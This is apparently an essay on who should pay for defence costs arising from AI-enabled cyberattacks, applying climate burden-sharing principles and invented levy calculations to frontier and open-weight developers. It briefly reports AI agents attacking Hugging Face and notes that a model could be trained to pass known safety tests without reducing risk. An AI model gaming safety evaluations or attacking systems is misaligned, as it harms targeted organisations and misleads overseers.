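In a standard example, two strangers come across two drowning children, and each can easily save one. The first stranger saves a child, and the second walks away. Nearly everyone thinks the first should save the other child too, but philosophers disagree about what kind of duty this is and how far it extends.

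David Miller argued in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011) that justice requires people to do their fair share and no more. Someone who has done their share may have humanitarian reasons to go further, but those who refused remain responsible for the rest. If covering Z.ai's share is a humanitarian act rather than a requirement of justice, a government can praise OpenAI for pledging $1 billion in subsidised access, but it has a weak case for a levy that forces OpenAI to pay more than its own share.

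Anja Karnein disagreed in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014). She argued that the child has a claim to be rescued even if the work is divided unfairly between the rescuers. On this view, the first stranger should save both children and then complain to the man who walked away. In his 2005 article, Caney similarly argued that the most advantaged have a duty to deal with climate harms that remain because others don't do their duty.

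Karnein seems right about the pond, where only one stranger is left to help and he would just get his clothes wet. A shortfall of $600 million a year is different because oil companies, banks and ordinary taxpayers could also help. If everyone who can afford it should take up the slack, and AI firms have 2 per cent of the ability to pay, they owe $12 million of the $600 million, which brings their total to $412 million. The argument relies on the ability-to-pay principle, so it has the same difficulty in singling out AI firms.

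One reply is that the frontier firms helped to create the problem, so it may be fairer for them to bear the shortfall than for someone who didn't, such as a retired teacher. Courts sometimes reason like this. If two people together cause a single injury and one is bankrupt, a court may make the other pay for all of it, because otherwise the victim would bear the loss. The Future of Life Institute's model law would apply the same rule to frontier developers who had worked on the same AI model.

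But Anthropic and Z.ai didn't work together. The rule is also hardest to accept when the solvent party contributed little. A frontier firm that caused 1 per cent of the harm would owe a hundred times its share if nobody else could pay. It seems reasonable to ask contributors for somewhat more of the shortfall than equally rich outsiders, but that doesn't justify charging them the whole $600 million. Caney would have an heir to a polluting fortune pay more than other rich people for the same reason.

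If frontier firms automatically covered every unpaid share, the government would also, in practice, have less reason to pursue those who owe the money. Caney has argued in later work that those with power over others have a duty to get them to meet their obligations. For a government, that could mean seizing criminals' money, or making payment a condition of selling AI services in the country, before it asks anyone else to cover the unpaid shares.

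Emergencies are an exception. If a frontier firm discovers that an open model can break into a widely used hospital system, and only its engineers can write the patch in time, it should help at once, whoever published the model. It can ask the government to reimburse it afterwards.

### Gaining from the sector as a whole

The last argument is that frontier firms should pay for the harm AI does, including harm from models they didn't build, because they gain the most from AI. This applies the beneficiary-pays principle to an entire industry.

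The beneficiary-pays principle is weakest as a reason to charge frontier firms for harm from other companies' open models, which is where it is most needed. Frontier firms gain a great deal from AI, but it isn't clear that they gain from open models that compete with their own. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Anthropic loses revenue when customers switch to these models, so it would be strange to charge it for Z.ai's share of the harm on the ground that it benefits from Z.ai.

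Frontier firms also benefit from open-source tools and published research, and a company that sells security scans may sell more of them when a rival releases a dangerous model. These benefits are much smaller than the firms' total revenue.

Suppose we ignore this and count all gains from AI, of which frontier firms receive 30 per cent. If they paid 30 per cent of the $600 million shortfall, they would owe another $180 million, for a total of $580 million. AI's other beneficiaries would owe the remaining $420 million. If beneficiary-pays applied to the whole bill instead of just the shortfall, the frontier firms would owe only $300 million, less than the $400 million they owe as polluters.

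A government can't simply add together the amounts from the four arguments. For instance, the $125 million for reaching the capability first reduces the shortfall, so charging for both in full would collect the same money twice. None of the arguments justifies charging frontier firms the full $1 billion.

### Europe's charge on medicines and cosmetics

The European Union has already chosen two industries to pay most of the cost of treating pollution that has many sources. Its revised Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive, adopted in November 2024, requires large sewage plants to add a fourth stage of treatment in steps between 2033 and 2045. This stage removes micropollutants, which are traces of drugs, cosmetics, pesticides and other chemicals that ordinary treatment doesn't catch. Companies that sell medicines or cosmetics in the EU must pay at least 80 per cent of the cost of building and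 running it. Governments have until the end of 2028 to set up the scheme and can fund up to 20 per cent themselves so that the charge doesn't threaten the supply of affordable medicines.

Each company pays according to how much of its substances it sells and how hazardous they are in wastewater. The directive exempts companies that sell very small quantities, as well as products that break down quickly or leave no micropollutants. The same rules apply to imports, so a company can't avoid paying by moving its factory abroad.

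The EU's lawmakers chose these industries because they considered them the main source of the pollution that makes the extra stage necessary. A study for the European Commission attributed about nine-tenths of the toxic load to them. The industries dispute this, and the cosmetics companies say the study greatly exaggerated their share. In 2025 companies from both industries asked the EU's General Court to annul the charge, and Poland brought a separate case in the Court of Justice. The industries argue that the charge breaches the polluter-pays principle, which is part of the EU treaties, and the rule that the law must treat like cases alike unless there is a good reason not to. Unlike Poland, the companies must first show that the directive concerns them directly and individually.

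Whether the charge is fair depends largely on the disputed study. If the two industries cause 90 per cent of the pollution and pay for 80 per cent, they pay less than their share, and leaving out pesticide makers costs them nothing. If they cause 50 per cent, three-eighths of their payment covers other people's pollution. By relying on the 90 per cent figure, the EU can defend charging only two industries without claiming that they should pay for pollution that others cause.

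The directive is a good precedent for charging a few large contributors to AI harms, but a poor one for charging them 80 per cent of the added cost. If frontier firms caused 40 per cent of that cost, they would pay double their share. The evidence is also much weaker for AI than in the European case, where a chemist can at least test the water and identify the substance.

### Treating like contributors alike

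A charge can treat a firm unfairly even if it covers only the harm that firm caused. Suppose two developers each cause $50 million of harm through models they sell in the same country. One keeps its model closed and is charged $50 million, while the other publishes its weights and is charged nothing. The first developer is paying only for its own harm, but it can reasonably complain that the law doesn't charge the second.

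The strength of the complaint depends on why the second developer pays nothing. A speeding driver still owes a fine when other speeders escape because the police can't catch everyone, but he has a much better complaint if the police never stop blue cars. A levy that tries to charge every large developer but fails to collect from some is like the first case. A levy that exempts open-weight models by law is like the second, unless there is a good reason for the exemption.

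Governments may be tempted to exempt developers of open models because closed firms are easier to supervise. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk doesn't cover open-source ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Ease of supervision is a weak reason for exempting Z.ai, a company with revenue and customers, but a better one for exempting a student who publishes a model for free. Size thresholds are also easier to defend when the firms above them don't have to pay everyone else's share, as New York's one-billion-tonne rule made them do.

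The fairest approach would probably be a levy on sales of AI services in the country, regardless of who built the model or where. Z.ai would owe the levy on hosted access it sells there, and so would a cloud company that rents out GLM-5.3. The levy would need no customs checks, but it would miss models that people download for free and run on their own machines, because there is no sale to tax. The defence costs those models add would remain part of the shortfall.

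### Competition and customers who switch

A levy at the level in the example would do little to help foreign rivals, though frontier firms will also raise this objection. Even if Anthropic alone paid the whole $400 million, it would cost about 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. AISI paid roughly $85 for one run of its network attack with a Claude model, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for a DeepSeek model. If Anthropic passed on the full cost of the levy, the Claude run would cost about 50 cents more, which is unlikely to drive away customers who already pay nearly twice as much for Claude as they would for GLM-5.2.

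But the added cost might be fifty times larger. The frontier firms' share would then be $20 billion a year, or 10 per cent of revenue if they earned $200 billion between them. Companies with large AI bills would have good reason to switch to open models, and many could, because those models have improved so much this year.

Switching could increase the harm as well as reduce the levy's revenue. Climate economists call a similar effect carbon leakage, in which factories move from a country that charges for emissions to one that doesn't. In AI, misuse could move from monitored models to unmonitored ones.

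Suppose 1,000 criminals use hosted models and each does $10,000 of harm before monitoring catches them. With an open model, each would do $40,000 of harm. If a levy made ten of them switch, the harm would rise by $300,000, which is tiny compared with $400 million for patches and hospital security. If 500 switched, it would rise by $15 million, and the levy would still do much more good than harm, provided the money goes to useful defences.

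Criminals may also respond less to prices than other customers do, since some of them don't pay. Help Net Security reports that attackers broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran AI models on them, costing the victims up to $1 million in the worst cases. Others resell such stolen access. But Google's analysts told Help Net Security that the cost of premium models is one of the main barriers for attackers, so a higher price might deter a few of them. The larger risk is probably that honest customers leave, because frontier firms would then have less money for the monitoring that catches criminals.

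Charging cloud companies that rent out open models would reduce the incentive to switch to them, but it would also make them slightly more expensive for defenders, who need them too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A levy of about 1 per cent would hardly have mattered to Hugging Face, but a charge high enough to drive open models off the market would have left it with fewer ways to respond.

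## Mixed rules and a worked division of one bill

Many climate philosophers now combine two or three principles instead of looking for one that can divide the whole cost. Where one principle gives an unfair result or no result, another covers the case. The choice of combination matters for AI firms because the same firm can owe a tenth of a bill under one rule and all of it under another.

### Why philosophers combine the principles

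India emitted 2.2 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2002, and Canada emitted 2.1 per cent. Page (2008), in *Distributing the burdens of climate change*, uses these figures to show the problem with charging by contribution alone, since India would get a slightly larger bill than Canada despite being much poorer. His *Climatic Justice and Atmospheric Burdens* also concludes that contribution must be combined with other principles.

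Ability to pay, by contrast, ignores who caused the problem. Page imagines that a few countries caused all of climate change by ignoring cleaner methods, while many equally rich countries emitted very little. Ability to pay would charge both groups the same. He also imagines heavy emitters who ruin their own climate and become poor, and doubts that the newly rich countries would owe them as much as rich countries owe poor ones today. He suspects that the principle appeals to people partly because they assume, without saying so, that the rich also caused the problem.

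In climate politics that assumption is roughly true. Developed countries emitted the most, gained the most and can pay the most, so they usually owe the most under all three principles. McLaughlin, in a thesis on climate burden-sharing, argues that ability to pay can stand in for historical responsibility. That substitution would be risky in AI, where a firm that loses billions may have built the model that attackers use most, while a very profitable firm may have contributed little to the threat.

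Combining principles can also leave too few people to pay. In *Compensation Duties*, Mintz-Woo raises this worry about rules that make a party owe money only if it meets several tests at once. Caney avoids the problem by applying the principles in sequence, so that polluters pay first and the rich then cover the Remainder.

Caney argues in *Distributive Justice and Climate Change* that nobody can settle climate burdens separately from a general theory of justice. Applied to AI, this means that anyone judging a levy must also look at the taxes a firm already pays. If a country already taxed AI profits at 60 per cent, the case for another charge based on ability to pay would be weaker. McLaughlin rejects the view that a general theory should settle everything, and a legislature could not reasonably wait for such a theory before funding a patch.

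### Page's three steps

Page separates the question of who pays from the question of how much, and uses a different principle at each step:

1. Ability to pay selects the payers. Anyone without enough for a decent life is exempt.
2. Past benefit sets each payer's first share. Those who gained more from emissions owe more.
3. Past contribution adjusts the shares. Among payers who gained equally, the heavier emitter owes more.

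This order protects the poor first and treats contribution as one factor among others. But Page doesn't say how large the adjustment in the third step should be, and he criticises other people's mixed rules for much the same omission.

One of these is a 2007 index from the charity Oxfam that gave equal weight to emissions and ability to pay. An even mix of its two scores gives the United States 43.7 per cent of the bill. Oxfam exempted countries that scored below 0.9 on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. Portugal scored 0.904 one year and 0.897 the next, so it would have gone from a full share to nothing. Another is the Greenhouse Development Rights framework, which gives ability to pay 60 per cent of the weight and responsibility 40 per cent, and ignores income below $9,000 a person. Under this framework, the United States would pay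 34.3 per cent, China 7.0 per cent and India 0.3 per cent. Page thinks this is the best of the rules he compares, though he finds no good argument for the 60/40 split either.

The first step is harder to apply to companies than to countries. A country can be too poor to feed its people, but a company has no basic needs apart from those of its owners, staff and customers. A reasonable substitute would be to exempt a firm that the charge would force to close, unless its products do so much harm that it would be better closed.

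### Polluter pays, then receives

Mintz-Woo and Leroux, who distinguish active from passive gains, call their rule "polluter pays, then receives". In his chapter, Mintz-Woo keeps the harms and benefits of an activity separate instead of adding them into one global cost. Polluters first compensate the people they harmed, then collect from the passive winners.

Mintz-Woo thinks emitting is wrong only if the polluter doesn't make these payments. He compares the polluter to an innovator who finds a better way to train doctors, and thinks society could justifiably pay such a person extra for benefits that the market doesn't reward. He also expects polluters to negotiate more willingly if they are offered a small reward as well as a penalty.

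Suppose a firm's model costs a hospital $5 million and saves a bank $2 million. If a government subtracts the saving from the cost, the firm pays the hospital only $3 million, leaving it $2 million short. Under Mintz-Woo's rule, the firm pays the hospital the full $5 million and then collects $2 million from the bank, so the firm still pays $3 million overall but the hospital is fully compensated.

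*Climate Injustice*, a critical review of Mintz-Woo and Leroux's article, objects that nobody should reward pollution or treat it as efficient. The reply is that emitters have to pay for their harms first, a point Princeton University emphasised when it announced the article. The order matters for incentives as well as fairness. Suppose the firm in the example would make $2.5 million by releasing the model. Society as a whole would lose $0.5 million, and so would the firm if it paid for all the harm and received all the benefit. But if it paid for only half the harm and still received all the benefit, it would gain $2 million and release the model anyway.

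Much of the harm from AI is untraceable, so AI firms will rarely pay for all of it. That makes payments to the polluter dangerous in the case of AI, and it would also be odd to bill a bank for security it never ordered. The duty to compensate each victim separately is worth keeping, because it stops a firm from using one person's gain to cancel another's loss. A government could cover the hospital's missing $2 million from ordinary taxes, some of which the bank pays. It would also have to avoid counting the bank's saving twice, by deducting it from the added cost and then billing the bank for it.

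### What fossil fuel companies would owe

*Time to pay the piper* (Grasso and Heede, 2023) gives the most detailed of these calculations. It estimates how much 21 oil, gas and coal producers owe for climate damage, and offers the result as a starting point for discussion, not a finished policy.

1. They estimate climate damage from 2025 to 2050 at $99 trillion, using a survey of 738 economists, and attribute $70 trillion of it to fossil fuels.
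2. They divide this equally between fuel producers, fuel users and political authorities, which leaves producers with $23.2 trillion.
3. Each company's share equals its share of global fossil fuel emissions from 1988 to 2022, counting the fuel it sold as well as its own operations.
4. Companies based in wealthier countries pay in full. State-owned companies in less wealthy countries pay half, and those in poorer countries pay nothing.
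5. Payments fall towards zero by 2050, as the companies leave fossil fuels or shut down.

Saudi Aramco accounts for 4.78 per cent of emissions and owes $1,110 billion. Russia's Gazprom accounts for 4.49 per cent and would owe $1,044 billion, but the fourth step halves this to $522 billion. Coal India would owe about $542 billion but is exempt. The 21 companies together owe $5,444 billion, an average of $209 billion a year. These amounts follow from the emissions figures, apart from rounding.

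Without the reductions, the same companies would owe about $8.3 trillion. Grasso and Heede don't pass the $2.9 trillion difference on to ExxonMobil or Shell, so no company pays for another's exemption. The victims, or whoever helps them, have to cover it.

The equal thirds are the weakest part of the calculation. Grasso and Heede chose equal shares for simplicity, and admit that there is no objective basis for weighting producers, users and governments. If producers bore half the responsibility, every company's charge would rise by 50 per cent. The fourth step also bases its discount on the wealth of the home country, on the view that poorer people need the taxes and jobs that state-owned companies provide. A private AI developer in a middle-income country would have a much weaker claim to that discount.

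### One invented bill

The following example applies the rules to four developers, using invented figures. AI adds $12 billion a year to a country's costs, which for simplicity excludes the attackers' own share. Firms A, B and C are frontier firms, and D is a foreign developer of open-weight models. "Untraced" is the part of the cost that investigators can't connect to any developer.

| | A | B | C | D | Untraced |
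|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 35% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| AI revenue | $60bn | $40bn | $45bn | $5bn | – |
| Makes a profit | No | No | Yes | No | – |

The next table divides the bill in six ways, in billions of dollars, and gives the moral premise behind each.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Left over | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | Causing a cost is a reason to pay it |
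| By AI revenue | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Those who gain from AI should pay, and sales measure the gain |
| By profit | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | Those who can best afford it should pay, whoever caused it |
| By contribution, D out of reach | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 4.2 | Nobody owes another contributor's share |
| The same, with A, B and C covering the gap by revenue | 5.94 | 3.56 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 | The industry must cover its members' unpaid shares |
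| The same, with the treasury covering the gap | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 (treasury pays 4.2) | Protection is a public duty when those responsible don't pay |

If D can't be reached, its $2.4 billion joins the untraced $1.8 billion, leaving a gap of $4.2 billion. That happens to equal A's own charge. When the frontier firms split the gap by revenue, A's total is

$$4.2+4.2\times\frac{60}{60+40+45}\approx 5.94.$$

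The choice of rule affects C most. It caused the least harm of the four developers but is the only one making a profit, so it owes $1.2 billion under polluter-pays and the full $12 billion under ability-to-pay. Ability-to-pay is also the least plausible rule here, because it divides the bill only among AI developers. If banks and oil companies were included, C would owe a small fraction of the $12 billion.

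D's contribution charge of $2.4 billion is nearly half its revenue, so it might not be able to pay even if the country could enforce the charge. Under the revenue rule, D would owe only $0.4 billion, which it could probably afford, but that is a sixth of the cost it caused. A developer that gives away its weights earns little from each user, so its revenue will tend to understate both its influence and the harm it does.

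Making A, B and C cover the gap requires the strongest premise in the table, that AI firms, rather than everyone who could help, have a duty to take up the slack. The three firms could also split the gap by profit instead of revenue, which would raise C's total from $2.50 billion to $5.4 billion.

Page's rule can give almost any of these results, depending on how one fills in the details. If only profitable firms pass his first step, C pays everything and the other steps have no effect. If all four firms have enough cash to pass, the second step divides the bill by revenue, which gives the figures in the table's second row. For the third step, one could average each firm's revenue share with its share of the traced contributions. A would then owe $4.87 billion, B $3.01 billion, C $2.51 billion and D $1.61 billion. One could also multiply the two shares and scale the results to total $12 billion.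 Both methods "adjust for contribution", but A would owe $7.30 billion under the second, $2.4 billion more than under the first.

Under Grasso and Heede's equal thirds, developers would owe only $4 billion of the bill, and users and governments would owe the other $8 billion. A would owe $1.4 billion, B $0.8 billion and C $0.4 billion. D would owe $0.8 billion, or half that if it qualified for the discount. The example also illustrates Mintz-Woo's worry about too few payers, since a rule that charged only firms that had both contributed and made a profit would collect $1.2 billion from C and leave $10.8 billion unpaid.

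### If the open-weight developer causes half the harm

The contribution shares are the least certain figures in the example, and D's is probably the hardest to estimate. Suppose investigators missed many attacks that used D's models, and its true share is 50 per cent. A's share then falls from 35 to 15 per cent and B's from 20 to 10 per cent, while C's share and the untraced share stay the same. The table shows each charge before and after this correction, in billions of dollars.

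| Rule | A | B | C | D | Left over or paid by treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution | 4.2 → 1.8 | 2.4 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 2.4 → 6.0 | 1.8 → 1.8 |
| By AI revenue | 4.8 → 4.8 | 3.2 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 3.6 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| By profit | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| D out of reach, treasury covers gap | 4.2 → 1.8 | 2.4 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 0 → 0 | 4.2 → 7.8 |
| D out of reach, firms cover gap by revenue | 5.94 → 5.03 | 3.56 → 3.35 | 2.50 → 3.62 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
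| Page's steps, by averaging | 4.87 → 3.46 | 3.01 → 2.31 | 2.51 → 2.51 | 1.61 → 3.73 | 0 → 0 |

The revenue and profit rules don't change. That makes them easy to administer, since nobody has to argue about attribution, but a firm whose models turned out to be much less harmful than expected would get nothing back.

The row in which the firms cover the gap is more troubling, because A's bill falls by only 15 per cent although its contribution fell by more than half. C did nothing different, but it pays $1.1 billion more because D did more harm than anyone realised. Other people's contributions now account for 65 per cent of what the three firms pay. The rule starts from the polluter-pays principle, but it becomes more like a tax on AI revenue as the gap grows. If the treasury covers the gap instead, A's charge falls in line with its contribution and taxpayers bear the uncertainty.

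The treasury's extra $3.6 billion also gives the government a reason to prefer low estimates of D's share, while A and B have a reason to argue for high ones. Whoever makes the estimates should therefore be independent of the government and of A and B.

### Who bears the charge in the end

Lawmakers can choose which firms pay a charge, but they can't control its incidence, meaning who bears it once prices, wages and returns to investors have adjusted. Suppose A, B and C pay the full $12 billion and pass 60 per cent on through higher prices. Customers then bear $7.2 billion, most of a charge that lawmakers aimed at polluters, while owners, staff and suppliers share the other $4.8 billion.

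Some of those users are the ones the levy is meant to help. A hospital that buys $1 million of services a year from A would pay about $59,000 more, assuming that A spreads the increase evenly and its sales don't fall. If the levy funded $100,000 of security at that hospital, the hospital would in effect be paying for more than half of it.

Taxpayers can also end up paying without anyone deciding that they should. C bears about $1 billion of its $2.50 billion charge itself, rather than passing it on. If it can deduct that amount from its taxable profits, it pays roughly $210 million less in ordinary tax at the American federal rate of 21 per cent.

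Whether any of this is unfair depends on why the firms owed the money. On the beneficiary-pays principle, customers gain from AI, so they have little to complain about. On ability to pay, it matters whether they are banks or students. The polluter-pays principle is less clear. Mittiga (2019), in *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, argues for counting emissions by what people consume instead of what factories produce, which would make the final buyer responsible. That is reasonable for petrol, because everyone who burns it emits carbon dioxide, but it fits AI poorly, since a person who uses a chatbot to write letters pays A without breaking into anything.

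Economists often defend letting firms pass a charge on to customers, because higher prices reduce demand for whatever does the harm. Faivre and Cen make this point in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but also warn that the burden may shift to poorer users and small businesses that build on other firms' models. Higher prices seem to do little to reduce misuse, because a 6 per cent increase would deter a school at least as easily as a gang that expects a $1 million ransom.

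The design of the charge affects how much firms can pass on, so the 60 per cent would change from one rule to another. When every large seller owes the same percentage of its sales, all of them can raise prices together. If C alone owed $12 billion, it would lose customers to A and B when it raised its prices, so its shareholders would probably bear more of the cost. In simple economic models, firms don't pass on a tax on pure profit at all, because the price that earned the most before the tax still earns the most after it.

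### Choosing what to tax

Faivre and Cen list misuse for cyberattacks among AI's externalities, the costs that fall on people outside a transaction. They say the best tax base depends on the purpose of the tax. A charge meant to change behaviour should fall as close as possible to the harmful activity, on something the firm can still reduce. A charge meant to share out gains or pay for public oversight can use revenue or profits.

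Defence costs need some of both. A charge based on revenue would bring in steady money for patches, but A would save nothing by making its models harder to misuse. Faivre and Cen discuss lower charges for firms whose systems do well on public safety tests. That would help as long as the tests kept changing. Otherwise, a firm could train its model to pass a known test without reducing the underlying risk.

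They also suggest taxing unusually high profits to charge for the risks of very large models, since the firms that gain most from such models would pay. In the invented example, this tax would collect from C, the smallest contributor, and nothing from A or B.

Each base has its own way out:

- A tax on tokens or on paid access to models misses the training of new models. It also encourages large customers to build their own.
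- A tax on rented computing power rewards firms that own their data centres.
- A tax on electricity use at data centres covers training as well as use, but firms can train their models in another country.
- A tax on AI revenue requires someone to decide which revenue comes from AI.

That last decision could shift hundreds of millions of dollars between developers. Suppose C sells its model as part of an office software package and so reports $30 billion of AI revenue instead of $45 billion. When the four developers split the $12 billion by revenue, C's charge falls from $3.6 billion to $2.67 billion and the others make up the difference, with A paying another $530 million. Faivre and Cen mention two possible remedies. One is to make companies put their AI business into a separate subsidiary. The other is to hold them to their own marketing, so that if C advertises the package as an AI product,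 the tax authority could count all the package's revenue as AI revenue.

Leakage to other countries is also a bigger problem when the government fixes the total than when it fixes the rate. To raise $12 billion from the frontier firms by revenue alone, the government would need 8.3 per cent of their combined $145 billion. If $6 billion of those sales moved to a developer it can't tax, it would have to raise the rate to 8.6 per cent, which would encourage a few more customers to leave. If it kept the rate at 8.3 per cent, it would collect $11.5 billion and have to find the other $0.5 billion elsewhere. A fixed rate with a treasury guarantee seems safer. Faivre and Cen note that customers are harder to move than data centres, which favours taxing sales where the buyer is.

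Exempting open-weight models, an option mentioned for some AI taxes, would cost very different amounts under different rules. On the invented figures, exempting D would forgo $0.4 billion if the charge is based on revenue and $2.4 billion if it is based on contribution.

A tax has political and practical advantages. In the United States, Congress can pass some tax bills by simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate. Tax offices already know how to audit large companies. But unless the law reserves the money, a later government can spend it on something else. Faivre and Cen give the example of American tobacco companies, whose fees help fund tobacco regulation.

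### Whether gifts should count

Anthropic and OpenAI already give away money and access to their models for defence, and either could reasonably ask for a discount on a later levy, because the added cost includes defence spending no matter who pays for it. A firm that has spent money on defence has therefore already paid part of the bill.

Suppose that without any gifts the added cost would be $12.5 billion. A then spends $200 million on free repairs, which prevent $700 million of other costs, so the total, including the repairs, falls to $12 billion. A's 35 per cent share drops from $4.375 billion to $4.2 billion. If the government ignores the gift, A pays $4.2 billion on top of its $200 million and is $25 million worse off than if it had done nothing. If the government credits the $200 million, to avoid collecting the same money twice, A pays $4 billion in cash and is $175 million better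 off than if it had done nothing.

It wouldn't be right to credit A with the whole $700 million that the repairs saved, because A and the other payers have already benefited from the lower total.

Crediting free access to a model needs more care than crediting cash. Suppose A gives defenders access with a list price of $1 billion, and providing it costs A $300 million. If the credit were set at list price, A could settle $1 billion of its charge for $300 million, and the fund would have $700 million less than it should for equipment and staff. The credit should be no more than A's cost, and less if the recipients would have spent less for the same result. Access that nobody uses should earn no credit, and neither should a free trial meant mainly to win customers.

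Even if credits are counted at cost, the firm still decides who gets help. It may prefer well-known software projects to rural clinics, or give what it has plenty of instead of what people need. Capping in-kind gifts at a quarter of a charge would limit this, because A would still have to pay $3.15 billion of its $4.2 billion in money that the fund could spend as it chose. General philanthropy shouldn't count at all, because a donation to an art museum covers none of the $12 billion.

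If D makes a similar request, it should get credit for money it spends on helping defenders, such as paying engineers to write patches, but not for publishing its model weights. Anyone can use its open-weight models for defence without paying, but attackers can download them too, and whatever defenders save already lowers the added cost. The same rule would deny A a credit for selling a model that happens to be good at finding bugs.

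If a levy gives no credit for help provided before it starts, firms have a reason to hold back help until then. Grasso and Heede offer oil companies a reduction for cutting production faster than a path to net-zero emissions by 2050 requires. Their scheme needs that incentive because each company's share of the bill depends on emissions up to 2022, which no company can now change. An AI levy that measured each firm's contribution to the risk afresh every year would already charge a firm less if it withheld a dangerous model, so a separate discount would reward the same decision twice. A free repair programme is different because it costs the firm money that the yearly measurement wouldn't take into account. A government planning a levy could announce now that it will credit such spending from today, provided that firms keep records an auditor can check.
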